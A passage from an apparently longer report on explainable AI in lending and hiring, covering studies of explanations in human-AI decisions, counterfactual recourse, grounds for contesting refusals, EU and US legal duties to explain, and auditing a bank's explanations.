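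Information overload seems to be the reason. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a short note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A loan officer may gain more from a warning that an applicant is unlike the bank's past customers than from a full explanation of the calculation.

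Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in earlier studies that seemed to show that explanations help. The models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the model and its explanations. The explanations helped, but the model was more accurate on its own, at 87%.

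Anything that makes people agree with such an accurate model more often will raise their accuracy. Suppose people accept 80% of its yes-or-no recommendations, whether right or wrong, and explanations raise this to 90%. Their accuracy rises from 72% to 80%, although they are no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used models that were about as accurate as people. They tested 1,626 participants on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the American law school admission test. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing the model's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. In a pilot study, people were less likely to accept wrong recommendations when they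 saw highlighted evidence for both possible answers than when they saw it only for the model's answer, but their overall accuracy was also lower.

### Larger reviews and newer trials

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles. The effects in the table are differences in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

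| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations versus no AI (4,589 participants) | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations versus AI alone (7,706 participants) | 0.09 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| The same, studies with some risk of bias | 0.11 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attributions versus AI alone | 0.11 |
| Similar examples versus AI alone | 0.07 |
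| Counterfactuals and anchors versus AI alone | −0.02 |

If performance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations does better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. Most of the benefit of these systems comes from the prediction. The weakest studies report the largest gains from explanations. When those studies are excluded, the average effect drops to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The differences between types of explanation could be due to chance.

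Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the model was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse (an effect of −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (0.3), although the uncertainty range includes zero. These results are compatible with Haag's small positive average, because explanations can improve people's use of a model while the model alone still does better.

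Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition, and none randomly assigned it, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Learning from feedback is also hard in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to see whether a customer defaults and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Written explanations don't obviously solve the problem. Bakdash and Kantarcioglu (2026) note that people generally find language models' explanations understandable, trustworthy and convincing, but that researchers know less about their effect on decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 new ideas. It found that written reasons made the evaluators rely more on the AI's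 recommendations. There were also signs that the evaluators rejected more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

Explanations can also make people distrust a model without making them better at correcting it. In an experiment from Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender rather than features relevant to the task. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

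The best results come from a slightly different task, in which experts chose whether to make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. In the two experiments of *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own abilities more accurately, and delegated more often and more effectively. But this explanation was global, so the experiments don't show that explaining each prediction would have helped.

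Per-prediction explanations may be hardest to understand in borderline cases, where people need them most. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 people with technical backgrounds either LIME or SHAP explanations of house-price categories. SHAP explanations were significantly harder to understand for cases near the model's decision boundary, such as loan applicants who were only just rejected would be in lending. Adding counterfactuals and examples of the model's errors helped participants predict what the model would do. An explanation can therefore teach people about a model even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

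### When a counterfactual is usable advice

A counterfactual is only useful as advice if the person can act on it. Huang and Grote give the example of telling a job applicant that being three years younger would have led to an interview. A program can avoid this by holding age fixed, but it can't easily determine what else is possible for a particular person. For example, one applicant may be able to find a better-paid job within months, while another has to care for a sick parent. Huang and Grote conclude that no single measure of difficulty can be used to choose the best advice for everyone.

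Realistic changes also have side effects. Counterfactual search usually treats features as independent, so it can raise an applicant's income without changing anything else. The refused loan applicant, with an income of 40 (in thousands of euros) and two missed payments, needed an income of about 51.7 to reach the threshold of 31 points. Suppose the bank also deducts 3 points from applicants who have been in their job for less than a year. If the applicant finds a new job that pays 52, the score is 52 × 0.6 − 3 = 28.2, and the bank refuses again.

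Side effects can also make the goal easier to reach. Suppose instead that the bank adds half a point for every thousand euros of savings, and the applicant has none. A raise to 48 thousand euros brings only 28.8 points, but if the applicant then saves 5 thousand euros, the total rises to 31.3 and the bank approves the loan. An adviser who treated income and savings as unrelated would recommend a larger raise than necessary.

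Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2021 to search for the easiest action instead of the closest input. Their method uses a causal model to calculate what else each action would change. To use it, the bank has to know how the features affect each other, which it may not be able to learn from its loan records.

Some actions improve an applicant's score without making repayment more likely. For example, a model might reward applicants for closing an unused credit card. Gunnar König and colleagues showed in 2025 that if a bank recommends such actions and many applicants follow the advice, the feature stops predicting repayment, and the retrained model may refuse people who did what the bank told them to do. The researchers recommend advising people to change only features that cause the outcome.

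A model can also change for reasons unrelated to the advice. The closest counterfactual is especially likely to fail after such a change because it barely reaches the threshold. Suppose the bank retrains the loan formula and each missed payment now takes off 22% of income instead of 20%. An income of 52 then scores 52 × 0.56 = 29.1, which is too low. An income of 55.4 would have been enough under both formulas.

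In 2021, Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju turned this idea into a method of searching for a change that still works under the least favourable of a range of similar models. The resulting advice is safer but more demanding, and in this case requires an extra 3,700 euros of income. A bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period and bear the risk itself.

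Even without retraining, a few realistic changes may not be enough, as the FinRegLab study found for complex credit models.

### What makes a decision wrong

An applicant who challenges a refusal needs a standard by which it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use the bank's own standards, because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Since it can't know who they are, it approves an applicant with features x if

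P(repays | x) > τ

where τ is the lowest probability of repayment that the bank accepts. In practice, it uses a model's estimate of this probability and whatever data it has on file, either of which can be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error, with the strongest grounds for a challenge at the top.

| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid |
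| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true features give a high enough probability of repayment |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about the applicant or a similar case |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for the applicant or a similar case, even if every decision is right |

Suppose a bank's threshold for lending, τ, is a 0.9 probability of repayment, and 80 out of 100 people with certain features would repay. The bank's rule requires it to refuse all 100. The 80 who would have repaid can object that this is unfair, but not that the bank misjudged the evidence, because it applied its rule correctly to what it knew.

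### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

People usually judge an explanation against rules of thumb. They expect similar applicants to get the same decision and a higher income to help. Freiesleben and colleagues show that a conflict between an explanation and such a rule proves little about the applicant's own case, even if the rule is correct.

In one of their examples, they trained a deep decision tree on 800 of 1,000 German credit records and searched for the refusal with the closest counterfactual. The applicant they found had asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382. According to LIME, too, asking for more money helped. This is absurd, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. The applicant could still easily use the explanation to get approved, by asking for slightly more. The tree is also an unusually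 poor model. It was right for 68% of applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%.

This argument can be stated exactly for an artificial model that estimates the probability of repayment from a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true probability is x, and τ is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

- An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the bank refuses. Someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The two are similar and should get the same decision, but the mistake is the approval. The refusal is correct.
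- An applicant at 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80 and a loan. LIME correctly reports that raising x lowers the estimate, although it should raise it. The estimate is wrong, but the decisions about this applicant and everyone within 0.1 are right.

A counterfactual can show that the model decides a similar case wrongly, while LIME can show only that an estimate is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues rank anchors equally with counterfactuals. For example, an anchor might show that the bank refuses everyone with a long loan and a low account balance, while the applicant believes that people with enough savings should always be approved. If that belief is right, the bank wrongly refuses people who have enough savings but also a long loan and a low account balance.

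However, if the applicant also has enough savings, the refusal contradicts the correct rule, which proves an error without any anchor. If the rule covers other people but not the applicant, as in the researchers' counterexample, the anchor shows only a nearby error.

The rules of thumb can also be wrong. A bank may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-olds can legally sign a contract. A very high income can come with irregular self-employment and a higher risk of default.

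### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that applicants need other evidence. The first kind is predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement between equally good models. In 2020, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured it on the records of criminal defendants. A model 1% less accurate than the best model gave the opposite prediction for 17% of defendants, and for 44% the prediction depended on which near-best model the developer chose.

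A bank could measure this for each applicant by repeating its training procedure with different random numbers and equally defensible settings. Suppose 70 of the resulting models refuse the applicant and 30 approve. If approval is correct, a model picked at random is wrong with a probability of 70%. If refusal is correct, the probability is 30%. It is therefore at least 30% in either case:

P(error) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

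This describes picking a model at random. It doesn't mean that this refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the votes don't show which answer is correct. A unanimous vote wouldn't prove the models right either, since they may all have learned the same error from the same data. But a split vote shows that the refusal depended partly on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

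A decision based on wrong input data, such as a missed payment recorded by mistake, is simpler to challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be able to see the data a bank holds on them and run the model on corrected values. The bank would find it hard to reject the new result without casting doubt on its own model.

The third kind of evidence is a fact that the model doesn't use. A professor who suspects a student of cheating will look at early drafts or handwritten notes, but an automated detector can't. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor with more evidence makes, on average, no more mistakes than one with less. The result doesn't transfer directly to real disputes, because applicants will mostly submit facts that help them and the bank has no model for weighing, say, a letter from a new employer. Someone has to judge the evidence, and the applicant has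 to explain why it matters.

### Review or reversal

Huang and Grote are also sceptical of counterfactuals but see more use for them, partly because they set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and require only the latter. The German applicant who was refused 1,344 but could have had 1,382 can't prove that the refusal was wrong, but has a good case for a review.

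Discrimination is a stronger exception. A job candidate who would have reached the interview had they been white can complain that race made a difference, regardless of whether the correct decision was to invite or reject both versions of the candidate. The counterfactual establishes that it did in the candidate's own case. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so their result doesn't cover this use of counterfactuals.

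A counterfactual explanation isn't always enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests, and the rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still need to show that the disorder had affected his answers and was irrelevant to the work, for instance with reports from earlier jobs.

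Checking for discrimination can also require many counterfactuals. A model that rejects a Black woman may still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but invite her if both were. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023. An employer who chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can pick harmless ones, such as "you would have been invited if you had a PhD." The candidate may then learn nothing about the role of race, even if everything the employer says is true.

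Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual about this ratio would reveal the mistake, but the applicant might receive one about something else. Showing the applicant the record would always reveal it.

Counterfactuals can still help people notice which missing fact matters. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as high-risk for chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would be different if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. The explanation points him to this fact only if he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

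Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model several times with changes of their own choosing. Freiesleben and colleagues want similar access for correcting data, but this proposal also lets people test suspicions about the role of race or a personality test. Queries have to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help people use their few queries well, though Huang and Grote don't say how much this would cost.

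### Faithful explanations that don't help

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still useless to the person who receives it. If 30 out of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant, a perfect explanation of the model the bank happened to choose includes nothing about the other 99. If the applicant missed two payments because a former employer withheld wages, it helps to know that the missed payments counted, but knowing that the payments' exact Shapley value was −18 adds nothing to the applicant's case.

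Some of the most useful information doesn't explain the prediction. Checking a copy of the applicant's record is the surest way to find a false entry, even though the record doesn't show how the model works. Huang and Grote argue that a model's uncertainty can also support a demand for review, although it isn't really an explanation.

These kinds of help differ greatly in cost. A bank could attach the recorded data to every refusal letter for almost nothing, but training a hundred models or employing people to read new evidence is expensive. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the burden could be significant, but suggest that if a decision-maker can't support challenges, it may be questionable to automate the decision at all.

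## Can a law say precisely what an explanation must contain?

A refused applicant usually can't get a bank to open its records or rerun its model unless the law requires it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have created several duties to explain, mostly in general terms such as "meaningful" or "specific". A programmer who has to produce the explanation needs to know more, including which question it must answer and how accurate it must be.

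### Five duties to explain a refusal

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask what an organisation does with their data, and paragraph 1(h) covers automated decisions. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not to mortgages. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation for uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, and Regulation B contains the details. The Colorado General Assembly passed a wider law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026.

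| Duty | What the company must explain | When the duty arises | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the consequences for the person | On request, after a fully automated decision with serious effects | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The assessment of creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | On request, if the assessment involves automated processing | Applies through national laws |
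| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the procedure, and "the main elements of the decision taken" | On request, after a harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | In doubt |
| US credit law | The specific, principal reasons for the refusal | After any refusal of credit, by software or by people | Applies |
| Colorado | The decision and the system's role in it, in plain language | Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision that the system materially influenced | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

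"Fully" in the GDPR's row is less strict than it looks. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that an agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Górski notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) that the directive is simpler to apply because it only requires automated processing to be involved.

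The duties also differ in content. Suppose the bank wrote, "Our software scored your application below our minimum, so we refused it." That covers the core of Colorado's notice, which is the decision and the software's role. Under Regulation B, however, a lender may not give a failing score as the reason and must name the factors that lowered the score, such as missed payments.

Colorado's notice must also tell people how to request further information, including the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. But the statute mentions the "principal factors" behind an output only in its definition of human review. The employee who reviews the decision must have enough information to understand those factors, but the applicant has no express right to that information. The 2024 law it replaces did require companies to disclose the principal reasons.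 Borrowers in Colorado will still get reasons under federal law, but rejected job applicants may not, unless the attorney general's rules add such a requirement.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. The Consumer Credit Directive requires EU countries to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so the wording and start date for a given applicant depend on national law. Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

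Article 86 is a harder case because the EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The change postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses on the Act's list, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Another law firm, COBALT, says these uses include creditworthiness assessment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't mention. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, so Article 86 formally already applies.

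The change probably delayed Article 86 in practice too, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the rule that makes a credit model high-risk has been postponed. The Act also exempts systems in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte report that this cut-off date has moved as well. A bank could use either point to argue that it does not yet owe an explanation under Article 86. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

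The answer may never matter for ordinary consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive replaces it for credit scoring. It could still matter for mortgages, which the directive excludes, especially if an employee makes the final decision and the GDPR's right doesn't apply.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

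The most detailed reading of any of the European duties to explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she couldn't afford the contract.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score.

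The ruling was final, but the company gave her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused on the ground that the company had already done its duty. She then sued before the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out what exactly the company should hand over and asked an expert. The expert's minimum list contained:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
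- the mathematical formula
- the value that each factor had in her case
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. She had good reason to check, because the score Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, although the phone company had refused her as a bad risk.

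The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires. The Court of Justice answered that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the specific result. However complex the system is, the company must give her a concise, easily understood explanation that lets her tell which of her data it used.

Handing over an algorithm fails this test because a formula or a record of every step doesn't let an ordinary person understand the reasons for a decision. The Court reasoned that people need that understanding before they can give their view of the decision or contest it, as the GDPR entitles them to do. Disclosing the formula therefore doesn't discharge the duty to explain, but this doesn't mean that a company may keep the formula from everyone.

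The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use the term. The refused loan applicant, with an income of €40,000 and two missed payments, could be told that an income of €52,000 would have been enough. However, the Court only allowed a national court to accept such an explanation and didn't require one, nor did it specify which data to vary or by how much.

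The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

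CK got less than the expert had proposed. The company must explain why the score it gave her differed from the one behind the refusal, but the judgment doesn't entitle her to other people's scores or to enough detail to recalculate her own. She has a right to a true explanation but no guaranteed way to check it herself. The Court of Justice of the European Union left the Vienna court to decide the dispute, more than five years after the Austrian ruling that CK was trying to enforce.

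### A trial specification for the loan refusal

Suppose a programmer has to turn the GDPR duty, as the Court reads it, into instructions for the loan formula, income × (1 − 0.2 × missed payments). The passing score is 31, and the applicant scored 24. To show how much the GDPR leaves open, the table lists seven things the programmer has to know and compares the GDPR with Regulation B and its official commentary. The last column fills the gaps with invented rules.

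| Item | GDPR | Regulation B | Trial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which data the company used and how it reached the result; a court may accept a counterfactual | What were the principal reasons? | For each feature, what is the smallest change that would have led to approval, with the other feature unchanged? |
| Baseline | Open | Applicants who just passed, or all applicants; similar methods are acceptable | The applicant's own file |
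| Grouping of features | Open, but the result must be concise | Sample reasons on model forms; more than four reasons are unlikely to help | All missed payments count as one feature |
| Permitted error | The explanation must describe what the company actually did; no margin | Reasons must be factors that the system actually scored; no margin | Every change in the letter must lead to approval when the bank runs the model |
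| Stability | Open | Open | Repeated runs on the same file must give the same letter |
| Audience | The person affected, in clear and plain language | The applicant, in a clear written statement | At least 8 of 10 test readers can say whether an income of €50,000 would have been enough |
| Part decided by people | Affects whether the duty applies; the required detail is open | Reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed, whether the score or an employee's judgment | The letter states who set the passing score and whether anyone reviewed the file |

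The trial rules produce this letter:

> Our software refused your application. It used your income of €40,000 and your two missed payments. You would have passed if your income had been €52,000 or if you had missed only one payment, with nothing else changed. Our managers set the passing score. No employee reviewed your file.

An outsider with access to the model can check the two changes by running it twice. The runs give scores of 31.2 and 32, so the explanation is right about both. A law could therefore define at least one useful kind of explanation precisely. But the GDPR specifies little more than who the explanation is for and that it must be true.

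A bank that prefers attributions has to choose a baseline. The American commentary accepts two, and they can lead to different letters, because low income can be a reason when an applicant is compared with the average applicant but not with one who barely passed. The commentary was also written for scorecards that give each factor separate points, whereas the loan formula multiplies its two features. A lender using that formula would need another method, such as Shapley values, to separate their effects.

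Grouping features can change the order of the reasons even if everyone accepts the numbers. Suppose a larger model has five features about late payments that each take off 3 points, while income takes off 8. Income is the main reason if the letter lists each feature separately, but late payments come first, with 15 points, if the letter groups them.

The rule about error has to cover the printed numbers as well as the calculation. The applicant needed an income of about €51,667. A bank that rounded this to the nearest €5,000 would print €50,000. That is only about 3% too low, but the advice would be false, because an income of €50,000 gives a score of 30 and another refusal.

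A rule requiring stable explanations can easily rule out correct ones. An applicant with an income of €39,000 and two missed payments would have passed with only one. With an income of €38,000, the same applicant would have needed to have none. The letters explaining these two decisions would differ, but both would be correct, so the trial rule requires stability only when the bank repeats the procedure on the same file.

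The part of a decision that people make may be the most neglected item. Suppose the applicant had scored 33, but a loan officer refused the application because the applicant's employer was about to close. A perfect explanation of the score would omit the real reason. In such a case, Regulation B requires the stated reason to come from the officer's judgment. Article 86 of the AI Act should also cover it, because the employer's closure is clearly a main element of the decision.

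The trial rules work well for two features but not for every model. As the FinRegLab study suggests, a bank with a complex model may have no single change to report, and the rules would have to cover that case. If they required the bank to search for pairs of changes, it would have 19,900 pairs to consider for a model with 200 features, and the applicant couldn't make many of those changes. A language model that reads an applicant's letters and bank statements has no fixed list of features to vary.

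### Matching methods to the legal text

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, translated the AI Act's duties into technical properties to guide the choice of explanation method. One of the three, a legal expert, read Article 86 as requiring an explanation to name all the features that influenced the output and no others, be stable and short, and resist deliberate manipulation to some extent. None of these properties appears by name in Article 86, so the list is an interpretation.

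The researchers graded ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. They began with estimates from ChatGPT and revised every one after reviewing the literature. To get a total for Article 86, they averaged the grades within three categories and gave each category equal weight. The table shows the results for four methods, calculated from the published grades and weights. DiCE is a program that searches for several different counterfactuals.

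| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's first place depends on weighting the three categories equally. If brevity counted for half of the total and the other two categories for a quarter each, Anchors would score 0.76 and SHAP 0.75. Sovrano and colleagues tested smaller changes to the weights of individual properties, and the rankings stayed the same. They didn't report testing different weights for the categories. Nothing in Article 86 determines whether brevity matters more than completeness.

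The grades also apply to methods, not to the particular explanations a bank sends out, so SHAP gets the top grade for faithfulness whichever baseline the bank uses. DiCE ranks below SHAP, yet it produces the kind of information that the Court of Justice suggested for CK. The Court was interpreting the GDPR rather than the AI Act, but the rights to an explanation under both laws are meant to help people contest decisions. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. A company can use their ranking to shortlist methods, but not to decide which question its explanations should answer.

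Technical standards could in principle fill this gap. The EU often passes a law in general terms and asks standards bodies to work out the engineering details. Regulators then presume that a company following an official "harmonised" standard complies with the law. The standards for the AI Act are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed the Act's timetable, cites this delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

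The finished standards may still not describe what a refused applicant should receive. The new regulation requires the European Commission to request standards for Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Those sections include rules on technical documentation, human oversight and the information that a software supplier gives a bank, but they don't include Article 86. A standard could therefore help the bank understand its software without specifying what it should tell the applicant.

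The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in 2025. It covers objectives and approaches for different users, but a company that follows it isn't presumed to comply with the AI Act.

### Górski's case for justification

Górski thinks the search for better technical explanations is misdirected. Developers created methods such as SHAP and LIME to find faults in their models, and the outputs mean little to a borrower. In studies Górski cites, even lawyers who saw such outputs were unsure how to interpret them. A bank that passes the numbers on to customers may formally comply with the law while telling them nothing they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

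The alternative builds on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, which the losing party can challenge, but nobody expects a record of the judge's brain activity or every passing thought. Judges also can't simply write that an expert has decided the case, even if they nearly always follow the expert. Górski argues that, similarly, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

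A justification in this sense sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connects them in an argument. The Consumer Credit Directive provides some of these rules. It requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate for the loan. A bank would therefore have to defend its use of the two missed payments, for example with figures showing that customers with such a record default more often. Using information about the applicant's friends on social media would be much harder to defend.

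This would explain why missed payments should count at all, which the trial letter doesn't do. American law doesn't require this justification. The commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. The applicant then learns the real reason for the decision, but not whether the rule behind it makes sense.

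But a justification can be convincing and false. Suppose the model refused the applicant mainly because of their postcode. The bank could still write a sound argument from the two missed payments and real default rates. If the applicant then showed that one of the missed payments was the bank's error, the model would refuse again. The comparison with judges fails here because a judgment can be overturned if its stated reasons are wrong, whereas a model's output doesn't depend on a letter someone writes afterwards.

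The law would therefore have to require both a faithful account of what the model used and a defence of using it. Despite the paper's title, Górski reaches a similar conclusion, interpreting the right to an explanation as covering both technical explanation and legal justification. Górski also suggests that language models could draft the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with fixed rules to limit false statements. This would make justifications cheaper to produce, but it would also make it easier to write good arguments for decisions that the predictive model made on other grounds.

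### Precise rules or open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. All five duties are mainly standards, so they can cover scorecards, boosted trees and language models without new legislation. Judges can also adapt them to the purpose of a particular request. For example, "meaningful information" can require more for a mortgage than for a phone contract.

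Without a precise legal standard, people are left uncertain about what they must be told, and this uncertainty most affects the person in the weaker position. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case, who advises the Court of Justice, thought that an explanation should cover both the general weight of each factor and the reasons for the individual result. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights. Under that reading, the refused applicant could learn that income usually matters most, even if the missed payments decided this case. CK won a final judgment but had to go back to court to find out what the judgment obliged the company to tell her.

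Precise rules make it easier to tell whether a bank has complied, but they can also become outdated or easy to evade. The American advice to give no more than about four reasons suits a scorecard with a dozen factors better than a model with hundreds of features. If a rule required one method, such as SHAP, a bank could comply and still choose the baseline and feature grouping that produced the least embarrassing letter.

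The American system combines the two. The statute requires specific reasons, and the regulation adds that a failing score does not count as one. The commentary describes acceptable methods, and model forms supply sample wording. Authorities can revise the commentary and forms without asking Congress to change the standard. Colorado has chosen a similar structure. Its legislature wrote into the statute that suitable notices vary between fields such as lending, employment and health care, and left the attorney general to add the details for each.

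Lawmakers can safely write some requirements as precise rules because those requirements don't depend on the type of model. A company can always disclose the data it recorded about a person, identify the version of the model and state what its employees decided. Lawmakers can also require that any change a company describes as sufficient for approval leads to approval when the company reruns the same model with that change. This test works for a formula, a boosted ensemble or a neural network, but a language model whose answers vary would need repeated runs and a minimum success rate.

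Sector regulators are better placed to set baselines, feature groups and the number of reasons in rules for their sector, because they know the usual data and can revise their choices. But regulators can't choose well until lawmakers decide whether the explanation is mainly for recourse or for contestation.

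## Can regulators test explanations and enforce the duty?

A bank that explains a refusal benefits from an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the recipient may use it against the bank. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a developer looking for bugs, who wants the most revealing explanation available. Researchers have also shown that a company can make common explanation methods produce misleading results.

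A bank can usually choose among many true explanations, so it doesn't need to lie. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals per person in the German credit records, which have 20 features. The choice of model adds more options. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked under boosted trees also worked under a logistic regression that reached the same decision.

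A regulator with the right access to a bank's model can test some kinds of explanation. According to the trial letter to the refused loan applicant, an income of €52,000 would have been enough for approval, and the regulator can check whether that is true of the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated black box has no uniquely correct explanation, which leaves a judge without a standard for rejecting a plausible one. That conclusion goes too far for explanations like the one in the letter. It is much harder to test whether the bank selected its true statements fairly.

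### Auditing from the letters alone

Suppose a consumer group collects decisions and explanations from a bank's customers but can't run the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases such a group would need to audit the explanations. They treat an explanation as a region, meaning a set of similar cases, and a simple rule for that region. For the anchor "income of at most 50 and at least two missed payments", the region is everyone who meets both conditions, and the rule is that the bank refuses them all. The group can look for other customers in the region, and a single approval would disprove the anchor.

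Explanations that allow exceptions require more data. The auditor then has to estimate what share of the bank's explanations are wrong too often, for instance for more than 10% of the people in their region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population that the narrowest explanation covers. With too few cases, every auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and some set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases on the order of

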